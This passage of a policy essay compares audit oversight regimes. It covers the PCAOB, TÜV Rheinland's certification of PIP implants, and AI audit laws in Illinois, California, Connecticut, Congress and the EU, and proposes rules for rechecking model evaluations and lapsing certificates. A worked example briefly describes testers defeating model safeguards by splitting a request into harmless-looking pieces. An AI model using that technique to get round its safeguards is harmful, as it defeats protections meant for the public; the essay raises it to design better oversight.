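Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after Enron collapsed. An accounting firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit companies listed in the US. The PCAOB sets auditing standards and inspects the firms, and it can fine them, bar individual auditors or revoke a firm's registration. The SEC appoints the board's members, approves its budget and can overturn its penalties.

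Inspectors visit the firms with the most listed clients every year and most others at least once every three years. They choose most of the audits they examine based on risk and a few at random. The most quoted figure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, which means that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The PCAOB (2026) cautions in its report on Deloitte that such a deficiency does not necessarily mean that the client's accounts were wrong.

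Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the rates for the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These "Big Four" combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

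EY attributes its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suggests instead that the inspectors have become more lenient. Since President Trump returned to office, the SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut the PCAOB's budget and staff. The House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision from the bill. In July a large law firm told accounting firms that there had "never been a better time" to challenge inspection findings.

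A firm can contest a draft report before the board and then ask the SEC to review the final version. The dates of this year's reports suggest that some firms may have done so. The PCAOB dated all the Big Four reports on the same day in 2025, but this year's dates run from 21 May for Deloitte and KPMG to 22 July for EY. The article describes this explanation as speculation about a confidential process.

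The fall is unlikely to be due to chance. The article puts the odds at 1 in 14,000, assuming that inspectors chose similar audits in both years. It is harder to tell whether the inspectors were too lenient. They still faulted a third of the audits they examined at BDO and Grant Thornton, and Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports faults in 66% of the brokerage audits inspected in 2025. But a board that wanted to please the most influential firms could be strict with everyone else. The Big Four's combined rate was also only 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, before it rose to 26% in 2022. The rate may always have depended partly on who was inspecting.

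Outsiders cannot settle the matter because the law keeps draft findings and challenges secret. An AI version of the PCAOB should at least publish how many draft findings it dropped after a challenge, and who decided to drop them. It could also copy, unchanged, the PCAOB's rule on criticisms of a firm's quality control. The PCAOB keeps these criticisms confidential for twelve months and publishes them if the firm has not fixed the problem by then, as it did with one firm in March (PCAOB, 2026).

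Inspectors also have to keep secret which audits they plan to review. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay the SEC $50 million, partly because senior staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect and had revised some of the files before the inspectors arrived.

### The PIP breast implants

In the EU, many risky products need a certificate from a notified body, usually a private organisation that a national government has designated for the work. The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays it. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, chose the German company TÜV Rheinland.

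TÜV approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In March 2004, after the EU had moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also certified the design. That design used a gel from the supplier NuSil, but PIP filled implants with an unapproved industrial gel from October 2002 until French health inspectors found out in March 2010. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP* reports that the company sold nearly a million defective implants. About 30,000 women in France were affected, and more than 18,000 of them had the implants removed.

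According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit in advance, and never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. French courts heard a slightly different account, in which TÜV's auditors acknowledged checking the purchasing department.

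The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, reports that PIP deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its computer system but did not falsify its records of buying the approved one. In 2004 it bought no approved gel and made about 20,000 implants. An auditor who compared the two figures would have known that the implants contained something else. A call to NuSil would have confirmed it, and so would a surprise visit, because PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they heard that auditors were coming.

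### Who pays for a false certificate?

PIP went into liquidation within two weeks of the inspection, so patients sued the certifier. One of them, a German woman named Elisabeth Schmitt, had received her implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV. Two German courts rejected the claim, and a third asked the EU's Court of Justice what a notified body's duties were.

The Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a product might not comply. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left each country to decide when patients could claim compensation from them.

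Three French appeal courts then reached different conclusions in 2021. In January, the court in Versailles found that TÜV had done nothing wrong. In February, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence upheld TÜV's liability and admitted the claims of 13,456 women (*Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). In May, the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) held TÜV liable for a limited period and awarded patients provisional sums of €3,000 to €6,000. That period began in September 2006, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021).

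In 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the Aix appeal court's finding that TÜV was at fault, and the liability of TÜV's French sister company, which had carried out audits as a subcontractor. But it overturned the order to pay damages, and the case went to another appeal court, in Lyon. The Aix court had made TÜV responsible for implants sold since April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and TÜV should have noticed the missing gel at its audit in November 2004. In two rulings in 2024, the Cour de cassation again accepted that the certifier could be liable for failing to make surprise or follow-up inspections, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*.

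TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) gives the company's defence, which is that PIP deceived everyone, that the criminal courts recognised TÜV as a victim of the fraud, and that TÜV's job was to check procedures, not to test finished implants. All this can be true without excusing the audit of November 2004, because a certifier that was deceived may still have overlooked evidence of the fraud.

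Liability was a large but slow deterrent. If each of the 13,456 women admitted in Aix received €3,000, TÜV would owe about €40 million. But nearly two decades passed between the audit that should have exposed the fraud and the 2023 ruling, which still left the damages undecided. The auditors who made the mistake may well have retired before anyone pays damages. An AI law could shorten such disputes by defining the auditor's duties, including which warning signs oblige it to investigate, and by requiring it to carry insurance, as EU law already required of notified bodies.

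### Visits without warning

The EU tightened supervision before the court cases had ended. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 24 September 2013 on the audits and assessments* (2013) advised notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every three years, and more often for risky products. Two auditors should spend at least a day at the factory and check a recently made product, preferably one taken from the production line. If a manufacturer might swap raw materials, the auditors should compare the amount of approved material with the number of finished products, the calculation that would have exposed PIP.

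To keep a manufacturer from obstructing a surprise visit, the Commission also said the contract should include an open-dated invitation in case the auditors need a visa, and should require the manufacturer to report when it will not be making the product. The notified body should be able to end the contract if it loses access.

This advice was not binding, but the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 later made unannounced audits compulsory at least once every five years. A separate measure from September 2013, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 920/2013*, required national authorities to review samples of the notified bodies' files, assess the bodies on site and watch them carry out audits, in some cases at least once a year.

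Some of these requirements may now be relaxed. In December 2025 the Commission proposed simpler rules for medical devices. The Finnish industry association Teknologiateollisuus, in its summary *Extensive Proposal to Amend Medical Device Regulations*, expects fewer unannounced audits and more remote ones.

An AI auditor can borrow these methods. A developer that knows a test is coming could give the auditor a more cautious model than its customers get, so the auditor should also buy access through an ordinary account and compare the answers. Counting computing power is the equivalent of counting gel. If a developer's records show far more computing than its declared training runs could have used, the auditor should ask what the rest was for.

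### What ISO/IEC 42006 demands

ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, adds to the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1. Accreditation bodies can use it as their criteria, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC FDIS 42006* (2025).

The contents list that ISO (2025) published shows that the standard covers conflicts of interest, liability, outsourcing, confidentiality, appeals and complaints. It has general and specific requirements for technical competence, which BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) explains by noting that the market is new. It also covers surveillance after certification, special audits, and suspending or withdrawing a certificate. ISO/IEC 17021-1 already sets the basic timetable of a three-year certificate with surveillance audits at least once a year.

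A compulsory annex governs how long an audit must take, so that certification bodies cannot compete by rushing them. The final draft, which ISO (2025) circulated early that year, based audit time on the number of people working on the organisation's AI systems, with adjustments for other factors. Headcount is a reasonable guide to the size of a management system but a poor one to the danger of a model, since a small team with enough computing power can build a very capable model.

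A body that met all these requirements would be well placed to judge whether a developer has a working procedure for testing its models, but meeting them would not show that the body could repeat the tests. Annual surveillance is also slow for a company that releases several models a year.

### Rechecking a model evaluation

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also propose tiered accreditation with endorsements for specialities, which would stop an auditor specialising in computer security from presenting itself as an expert on biological weapons.

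PCAOB inspectors check whether an auditor collected enough evidence, without redoing the audit. The colleges in Gujarat took the measurements again. An AI body would need to do both, because an auditor can keep excellent records of a weak test. To recheck a test of dangerous capabilities, it would need:

- an exact copy of the model that the auditor tested, including any version without refusal training
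- the safeguards, instructions and tools that were active during the test
- the tasks, the software that ran them, and the attempts, time and computing power allowed for each
- complete transcripts, including any runs the auditor discarded and the reason for discarding them
- the grading rules and the original grades
- secure computers, its own specialists, and a legal right to obtain all this from both the developer and the auditor

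The recheckers can start most easily with the transcripts, which they can read without running the model. If the auditor reported that a model completed three tasks and the transcripts show seven, the report is false.

If the grades are right, the people checking the auditor can run the same test again, but they should expect some differences. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing a task on each attempt. Over ten attempts, it has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. Two honest testers who each make ten attempts will disagree nearly half the time about whether the model can do the task. A gap of one or two tasks out of 40 proves little, but repeated gaps in the developer's favour deserve an investigation.

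Finally, the recheckers can try to elicit stronger performance from the model with their own methods. If they succeed where the auditor failed, the certificate may have to be withdrawn, but the auditor may only need better training. The rechecking body should reserve its harshest penalties for missing or altered records, which are much better evidence of dishonesty than a failure to elicit the model's full performance.

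The incentive condition from earlier gives a rough estimate of how many rechecks such a body needs. In that invented example, a false pass stopped being profitable when the chance of exposure reached 15%. If a recheck would expose 60% of false passes, the body would have to recheck a quarter of all audits, or six a year for twelve developers audited twice a year. If each recheck took as much work as METR's assessment at Anthropic, three or four full-time specialists could do them all. A complete audit could take several times as much work, but the cost of rechecking would still be small compared with that of the audits. The body should pick the audits at random, and only after the auditors have submitted their reports.

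Independence from the government of the day is harder to arrange. The PCAOB's compulsory fees did not protect it from the SEC. Fixed terms and a budget set several years ahead would give an AI body some protection, though a determined legislature could remove both. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. A weak auditor of auditors could do this by giving official approval to audits that nobody had properly checked.

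### When a certificate should lapse

A certificate can stop being valid in three ways. It lapses automatically when one of its conditions is no longer met, even if nobody has done anything wrong. The certifier suspends it while investigating a doubt, and withdraws it after deciding that the holder does not meet the standard. Automatic lapse matters most for AI, because a certifier that had to investigate every update could never keep up.

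Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state their assumptions and expire when an important one fails. They would combine periodic deep reviews of slow-moving matters, such as a company's safety culture, with reviews after new releases and serious incidents, and automatic monitoring of things that change daily. A certifier could turn this into rules such as these:

| Trigger | Effect on the certificate | What restores it |
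|---|---|---|
| New version of the model | Does not cover the new version | Repeat tests, fewer if the changes prove superficial |
| Weakened or replaced safeguards | Lapses | A new attempt to break the safeguards |
| New tools, or access for new groups of users | Does not cover the new use | Tests under the new conditions |
| Serious incident that casts doubt on a tested claim | Suspended | An explanation of the cause, and a successful retest |
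| Refused access or false information | Withdrawn | A new application |
| End date | Lapses | A full reassessment |

The end date guards against changes that nobody reports. Medical device certificates in the EU currently last five years at most, a limit that the Commission's December 2025 proposal would remove. Notified bodies would carry out periodic risk-based reviews instead (Morgan Lewis, *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations*, 2025). Osborne Clarke says a practical reason for the change is that notified bodies struggle when many certificates need renewal at about the same time. An AI certifier could avoid this by staggering its end dates. It should still have end dates, because a certificate without one would stay in force if somebody forgot to review it, instead of lapsing.

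The certificate holder should not be the only one responsible for reporting bad news. In 2021 the American defence contractor MORSECORP gave the Department of Defense a score of 104 out of 110 for its own cybersecurity. A consultant told the company in July 2022 that the true score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after it received a government subpoena, and in March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case. The consultant had correctly identified the error in the company's self-assessment but reported it only to the company. An AI auditor that discovers a false certificate should have to tell the certifier at the same time as the developer.

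The certifier also needs a public register showing the current status of every certificate. The owner of a certification mark must take reasonable steps to control it, and can hardly do so if customers cannot tell which version of a model the mark covers.

### One certificate through an update

Suppose a certifier uses the cyber capabilities standard described earlier, and a developer applies with version 3.0 of its model. Without its safeguards, the model completes seven of the 40 network break-in tasks. The limit is four, so testers spend 200 hours attacking the safeguarded version, without getting it to complete any. On 1 March the certifier issues a certificate for version 3.0 with those safeguards, valid until 1 September. The register also records a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

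In April the developer trains the model further to make it better at programming and calls the result version 3.1. The fingerprint no longer matches, so the certificate does not cover the new version, however small the developer considers the change. Version 3.0 keeps its certificate and stays on sale.

On 13 April a tester starts running the 40 tasks on version 3.1, which completes nine of them. The difference is more than superficial, so the certifier orders a new attack on the safeguards. Five full-time testers can do 200 hours of work in a week. On the fourth day, one of them gets the model to complete a task by splitting the request into harmless-looking pieces, so version 3.1 fails.

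The testers then try the same trick on version 3.0, and it works there too. The certifier suspends that certificate the same day and updates the register, although version 3.0 has not changed since March. The developer writes a better filter and installs it on version 3.0 immediately. A developer should not have to wait for permission to make a model safer, but the certificate remains suspended until testers have attacked the new filter. They spend another 200 hours on each version without success, and on 8 May the certifier issues two new certificates.

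The update took nearly four weeks, a long time when competitors release models every month. A developer might respond by updating less often, which would delay useful repairs as well as new abilities. One possible remedy comes from the Commission's medical device proposal, which includes a plan for the manufacturer and the notified body to agree in advance how to handle certain changes. An AI developer and its certifier could agree, for example, that a change to the model's tone requires testing on only the 40 tasks, and that the certificate will cover the new version if the score does not rise. Version 3.1 would not have qualified, because its score rose from seven to nine.

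## How current AI laws and bills measure up

Illinois has passed the first American law requiring AI developers to undergo independent audits, starting in 2028. California has passed rules for AI auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. Connecticut is preparing a pilot scheme and Virginia is studying the idea. A bill in Congress would go further than any of the states and override some of their laws. In Europe, developers that have signed the EU's code of practice already have to look for outside evaluators. Nearly all of these schemes let the developer choose its own auditor.

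### What has passed, and when it starts

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had safety and transparency laws for large AI developers, but Illinois went significantly further by requiring annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the audit requirement begins a year later.

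California's SB 813 became law on 9 September as Chapter 179 of the year's statutes, as the legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows. An early version also offered developers protection from lawsuits. Courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if a state-approved private body had certified its model. Legislators dropped that presumption well before the final vote. AI Frontiers reports that the bill failed this session, but it was apparently describing the older version.

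California's SB 813 concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a state approves to assess AI. Its final text gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating them (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). From 1 January 2029, a companion law, AB 1405, bars anyone who has not registered with the same agency from offering, selling or conducting audits of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

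Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law on 27 May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026). Section 33 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) sets up a pilot with up to five IVOs. The pilot takes effect on 1 July 2027 and ends on 30 June 2030.

Virginia has no scheme yet, but this year it enacted HB 797, which requires a legislative commission to study the licensing of IVOs and recommend a law. Legislators could consider a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The Coalition campaigns for such laws and advised legislators on the Illinois and California bills.

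Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the federal FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as still in committee in September, and MLex (2026) described federal legislation as stalled that month. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The table leaves out Virginia, which has no rules to compare. Its last two columns cover the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the EU's rules for notified bodies, the organisations that certify some high-risk AI systems.

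| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Connecticut pilot | FRONTIER Act | EU code of practice | EU notified bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, audits from January 2028 | Laws, IVO criteria due by January 2028, registration from January 2029 | Law, pilot from July 2027 | Bill in the House | Voluntary, published July 2025 | Law, rules for these bodies since August 2025 |
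| May the auditor build or sell AI? | No explicit ban | No explicit ban | No explicit ban | IVOs must be independent of the AI industry | No explicit ban | Not high-risk AI |
| Who writes the standard? | Developer, on topics the Act lists | State sets criteria for IVOs, auditors follow industry standards | Each IVO, with state approval | Developer above a federal minimum, IVOs with federal approval | Developer, following the code | Legislators and standards bodies |
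| Who appoints and pays? | Developer | Developer, if it wants an audit | Payment not specified | Developer | Developer appoints | The company seeking the certificate |
| Which ties are barred? | Financial interests in either direction | Interests that impair independence, judging one's own work, some job moves | IVO proposes its own policy | Financial interests, with more rules to follow | Financial, operational or management dependence | Ties to the company or its competitors, and consultancy |
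| Who gets the full report? | Developer | Developer | Not specified | Developer, and IVO reports go to a federal official | EU's AI Office, where confidentiality allows | The company, and authorities on request |
| Who checks the auditor? | Nobody | State agency or accountancy board | State consumer protection department | Federal licensing, for IVOs only | Nobody regularly | National authorities |
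| What follows a failure? | Publication and a possible fine | Nothing automatic | No verification, or suspension | Fines, and an emergency order if the danger is imminent | Possible action by the European Commission | No certificate |

### Which developers the American schemes reach

The Illinois Act and the FRONTIER Act both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Neither covers a model trained with less, however dangerous it is. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise this threshold but not lower it. The official could exempt models that turned out to be harmless, but could not extend the law to smaller models if better training methods made them dangerous.

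Illinois requires audits only of developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. The federal bill requires an annual audit of developers that, over three years combined, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A start-up that had spent $2 billion and had $100 million in revenue over those three years would need an audit under the federal bill but not in Illinois. If it had no revenue, neither Illinois nor the federal bill would require an audit.

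The federal bill adds continuous assessment by a licensed IVO for "very large" developers, meaning those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same three years.

### Could a rival be the auditor?

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has "a financial interest in the other party". Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, so neither could audit it. But a competitor that owned no shares could argue that it met this condition, because benefiting financially from the developer's failure is not a financial interest in the developer. A court might still disqualify the competitor, because the Act requires the audit to be "independent" but does not define the word.

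It is also unclear whether a consulting contract or a joint business counts as a financial interest. Anthropic's evaluator Accenture sells Claude to its clients, so this could be one of the first questions the Illinois attorney general has to answer.

The FRONTIER Act has the same ban on financial interests for annual auditors. An IVO would also have to prove its "independence from the artificial intelligence industry", which should exclude competitors and probably Accenture. The phrase is harder to apply to an IVO that gets all its fees from AI developers. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on this, and IVOs would have to report where their money comes from. The rules could cap an IVO's income from any one developer, though there may be too few very large developers for a cap to work.

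California's AB 1405 has the most detailed rules on outside ties. A registered auditor may not judge a system or control that it materially helped to design or run. The people doing the audit may not discuss employment with the client during the audit. An auditor also may not assign anyone who worked for the client within the previous year in a role closely connected with the subject of the audit.

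Legislators removed one useful safeguard. An earlier version of the bill, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, barred an auditor from taking a job with the client for a year after the audit. Under the final law, an auditor can sign a favourable report and start negotiating for a job with the client within days.

Accountants can satisfy AB 1405's independence rules by following their own profession's rules. This avoids duplication, but if the agency finds that an accounting firm in good standing has broken the law, it must refer the case to the state's accountancy board. The board will therefore need to learn a good deal about AI.

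### The developer's promises as the standard

An Illinois audit checks compliance with the section of the Act that requires each large developer to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework has to cover ten topics, including tests for dangerous capabilities, protection of the model from theft, and risks from the company's own use of its models. The Act sets no limit on acceptable risk, so a developer can still make the audit easier to pass by promising less. It can also revise its promises if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

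Connecticut lets each IVO propose the risks it will check, the level of risk it considers acceptable and the measurements it will use. The consumer protection department then approves the IVO and sets minimum standards in a written agreement. This could produce better tests than a legislature would write, but an IVO looking for customers has a reason to propose a standard that most of them can meet. With no more than five IVOs, the department should at least have time to read the proposals closely.

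A developer in the Connecticut pilot can use its verification as evidence if someone sues it over an injury or property damage, provided the case concerns a risk the IVO was approved to assess. It loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored a correction the IVO required. The verification is also no defence against the state attorney general. That limit is sensible, because a developer should not be able to buy protection from law enforcement. California gives developers less protection, making an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

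California's agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies before it settles its criteria for IVOs. The engineers know where the tests are weak. They would also help decide who is fit to judge their employers, although the agency has the final say.

The FRONTIER Act would set federal minimum requirements for developers' frameworks. An IVO would then judge whether a developer had reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Read literally, this test could allow a large risk. A model likely to bring $50 billion in benefits would pass despite a 10% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, because the expected damage is $10 billion. If an IVO doubted the 10% figure and used 1% instead, the expected damage would fall to $1 billion, and it would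 be hard to prove the IVO wrong.

### Success fees and the choice of auditor

Illinois and California both forbid developers from making an auditor's pay depend on the audit's result. California also expects IVOs to charge reasonable market rates, and under AB 1405, reasonable pay for an audit does not by itself compromise the auditor. Connecticut's statute does not mention payment.

None of the American laws takes the choice of auditor away from the developer, although this reform has the best evidence behind it, from Gujarat, Italy and laboratory experiments. Illinois already has part of what the reform would need. From 2027, each large developer must pay the state's emergency management agency a share of the cost of administering the Act. The legislature could extend this charge to cover the audits and have the agency assign auditors at random from a list of qualified firms.

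### Supervising the auditors

Illinois has no licence, register or inspection for auditors. The Act requires them to be competent and to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but it sets no penalty for an auditor that passes a developer it should have failed. California has a register for auditors but, unlike Illinois, doesn't require audits. The Californian register would probably apply to an Illinois audit only if the audit also assessed compliance with Californian law.

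The Californian register depends largely on complaints. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency may then investigate and remove the auditor after giving it a chance to fix or contest the problem. Auditors must keep their evidence for ten years and may not punish employees who report misconduct. These rules make misconduct easier to prove once somebody suspects it. But only the client receives the audit report, and it has no reason to complain if the audit was lenient.

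The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs a better incentive. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified did not reach the required level of safety, unless the IVO showed that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Because a false pass could end the IVO's business, this rule greatly increases L, the term in the earlier incentive condition for what an auditor loses if someone exposes a false pass.

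A larger penalty can apply only if someone discovers the false pass. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists an annual GAO report on the IVO market and on IVOs' independence from the industry, but no random rechecks. The Illinois, California and Connecticut laws do not provide for them either. The federal licence would also not cover the annual auditors, who could work under much the same conditions as in Illinois.

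### An Illinois audit from beginning to end

An invented example shows how these gaps could combine. A developer with $3 billion in revenue in 2027 promises in its framework that no more than 50 employees will use a new model until the safety team has tested it for dangerous cyber capabilities. In January 2028, 600 engineers start using a new model because it makes them much faster. The safety team tests it 19 days later and finds that it can break into well-defended computer networks without help.

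In February the developer asks two firms to bid for its first audit. One bids $2.5 million and would choose which engineers to interview. The other bids $1.5 million and would rely mostly on documents. The developer hires the cheaper firm, which the Act allows, and could defend the choice on price alone. The "generally accepted auditing standards" that the Act mentions hardly exist yet for frontier AI.

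The contract sets a fixed fee. If the auditor hopes to keep the client for five years, $7.5 million in fees depends on keeping the developer satisfied. The Act does not stop the developer from mentioning that it will soon need audits of its European business too.

The auditor starts work in April. It has a right to everything "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises, and may forbid copying and even note-taking. These rules have good security reasons, but they make it harder to follow up evidence. One of the auditors compares the date of the safety test with a log of who used the model, and notices the 19 days. She cannot take the log away, so she has to remember the figures.

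The developer could also argue that the log was not reasonably necessary. The Act has no quick procedure for settling such a dispute, so the auditor would have to give in, refuse to finish the audit, or describe the missing evidence in the report. The auditor has to state its methods and the nature of the information it reviewed, so a careful reader might notice that evidence was missing.

In May the auditor drafts a report concluding that the developer did not substantially comply. The developer replies that the engineers were only "evaluating" the model, that nothing went wrong and that the safety team did run the test. The Act requires the report to describe material deviations and the reasons for them, but the auditor decides what is "material" and what counts as substantial compliance. A nervous auditor could write that the developer substantially complied, with a short delay in one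 test, which would be defensible but would lead most readers to miss the problem.

The developer can also keep asking for changes. It has to publish within 30 days of receiving the audit report, but the Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. If the developer and auditor treat each version as a draft, the 30-day period may not start for months.

Suppose the auditor refuses to change its original conclusion and delivers it on 1 June. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report by 1 July. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. Citing cybersecurity, it removes the number of engineers, the 19 days and the model's test results. The public learns that there was a "deviation in the timing of one internal assessment".

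The state receives the same redacted copy. The attorney general can request access to the report, but the Act lets the developer redact that copy too. The Act's secrecy provisions also cover unredacted reports that officials hold, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation. Confidentiality terms may prevent the auditor from volunteering the redacted details.

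An employee could supply them instead. The Act protects staff who handle safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general, and it bars developers from using contracts to silence them. In this example, such a report is probably the most likely way for the state to learn about the 19 days and to expose an auditor that had left them out.

If the attorney general sues, the court can fine the developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which is less than three hours of the developer's revenue. The fine for a later violation can be up to $3 million. The Act does not let the state stop the engineers from using the model, and people who think the violation harmed them cannot sue under the Act.

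In 2029 the developer needs another audit. It can hire a different firm without explaining why, and the first auditor, which told the truth, has lost $6 million in expected fees. The developer can also raise the limit in its framework from 50 employees to 1,000 if it publishes a justification.

With an honest report, the developer would still have had to admit publicly that it deviated from its framework, a named auditor would have signed the findings, and the full report would have to stay on file for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. The biggest improvement would be to have the auditor send the unredacted report to the attorney general on the day the developer gets it. That would cost almost nothing and would make redactions and repeated drafts much less useful.

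### What the federal bill would change

Under the FRONTIER Act, the same 19-day breach could cost the developer far more, because the maximum fine is $1 million per violation per day. If a court found that the violation continued for all 19 days, the total could reach $19 million. The developer would still choose its annual auditor, and the public would still get a redacted report.

An IVO would have more power. It could see unredacted records at any time. If it decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then restrict or suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with the possibility of renewal. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order.

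In return, the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. The sponsors' summary names the Illinois Act as one of the clause's targets. Illinois has planned for a milder form of cooperation, in which developers could comply with a federal law instead of the state's if the federal audit requirements were substantially equivalent or stricter. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how well the federal licensing works, because states could not easily step in if it worked badly.

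### Europe's two sets of rules

Article 31 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to the owner-use ban than any of the American rules. A notified body must be independent of the company whose system it assesses and of that company's competitors. Its managers and assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, and the body may not do consultancy that could compromise its judgement. The Article therefore covers the conflict that trademark law addresses and another that trademark law does not. The company seeking a certificate still chooses the notified body, as PIP chose TÜV Rheinland.

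The EU AI Act's rules on notified bodies have applied since August 2025, but they matter little for frontier models because a developer does not need a certificate from a notified body to release a general-purpose chatbot. Notified bodies deal with systems such as some biometric identification tools and AI in regulated products like medical devices.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers frontier models. Developers can sign it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, but Meta refused. The code's safety chapter calls for independent outside evaluators to test models that pose systemic risks, in addition to the developer's own tests. A developer may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looked early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The second exception is realistic while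 evaluators are scarce, but a developer is also less likely to find one if it offers unattractive terms.

Under the code, an outside evaluator must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or for its management. California's SB 813 requires IVOs to be independent only in their operations and management. Its rule on money is that financial relationships must not affect an IVO's judgement. The code also calls for the developer to give the EU's AI Office any reports by its outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality permits, while the evaluators control the publication of their findings. This is considerably better than in Illinois, where the developer publishes the report and decides what to redact.

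Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to demand access to the model. No American law on the list provides for this. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer in the Illinois example, 3% would be $90 million. The Commission can evaluate a model when the developer's information is insufficient or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk, so its evaluations serve as an occasional second opinion rather than a yearly audit.

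### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's plan

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, a provision that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

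The objection about licences is more serious for the independence of audits. An evaluator with no licence to lose would risk less by giving a false pass than an IVO would under the FRONTIER Act. Going to court first would protect developers from an order made for political reasons. But it would be slower than letting the Secretary of Commerce act and then defend the decision at a hearing, and a few days could matter if the danger was imminent.

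Dario Amodei proposed more in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants the law to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside developers, and to let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The Trump adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

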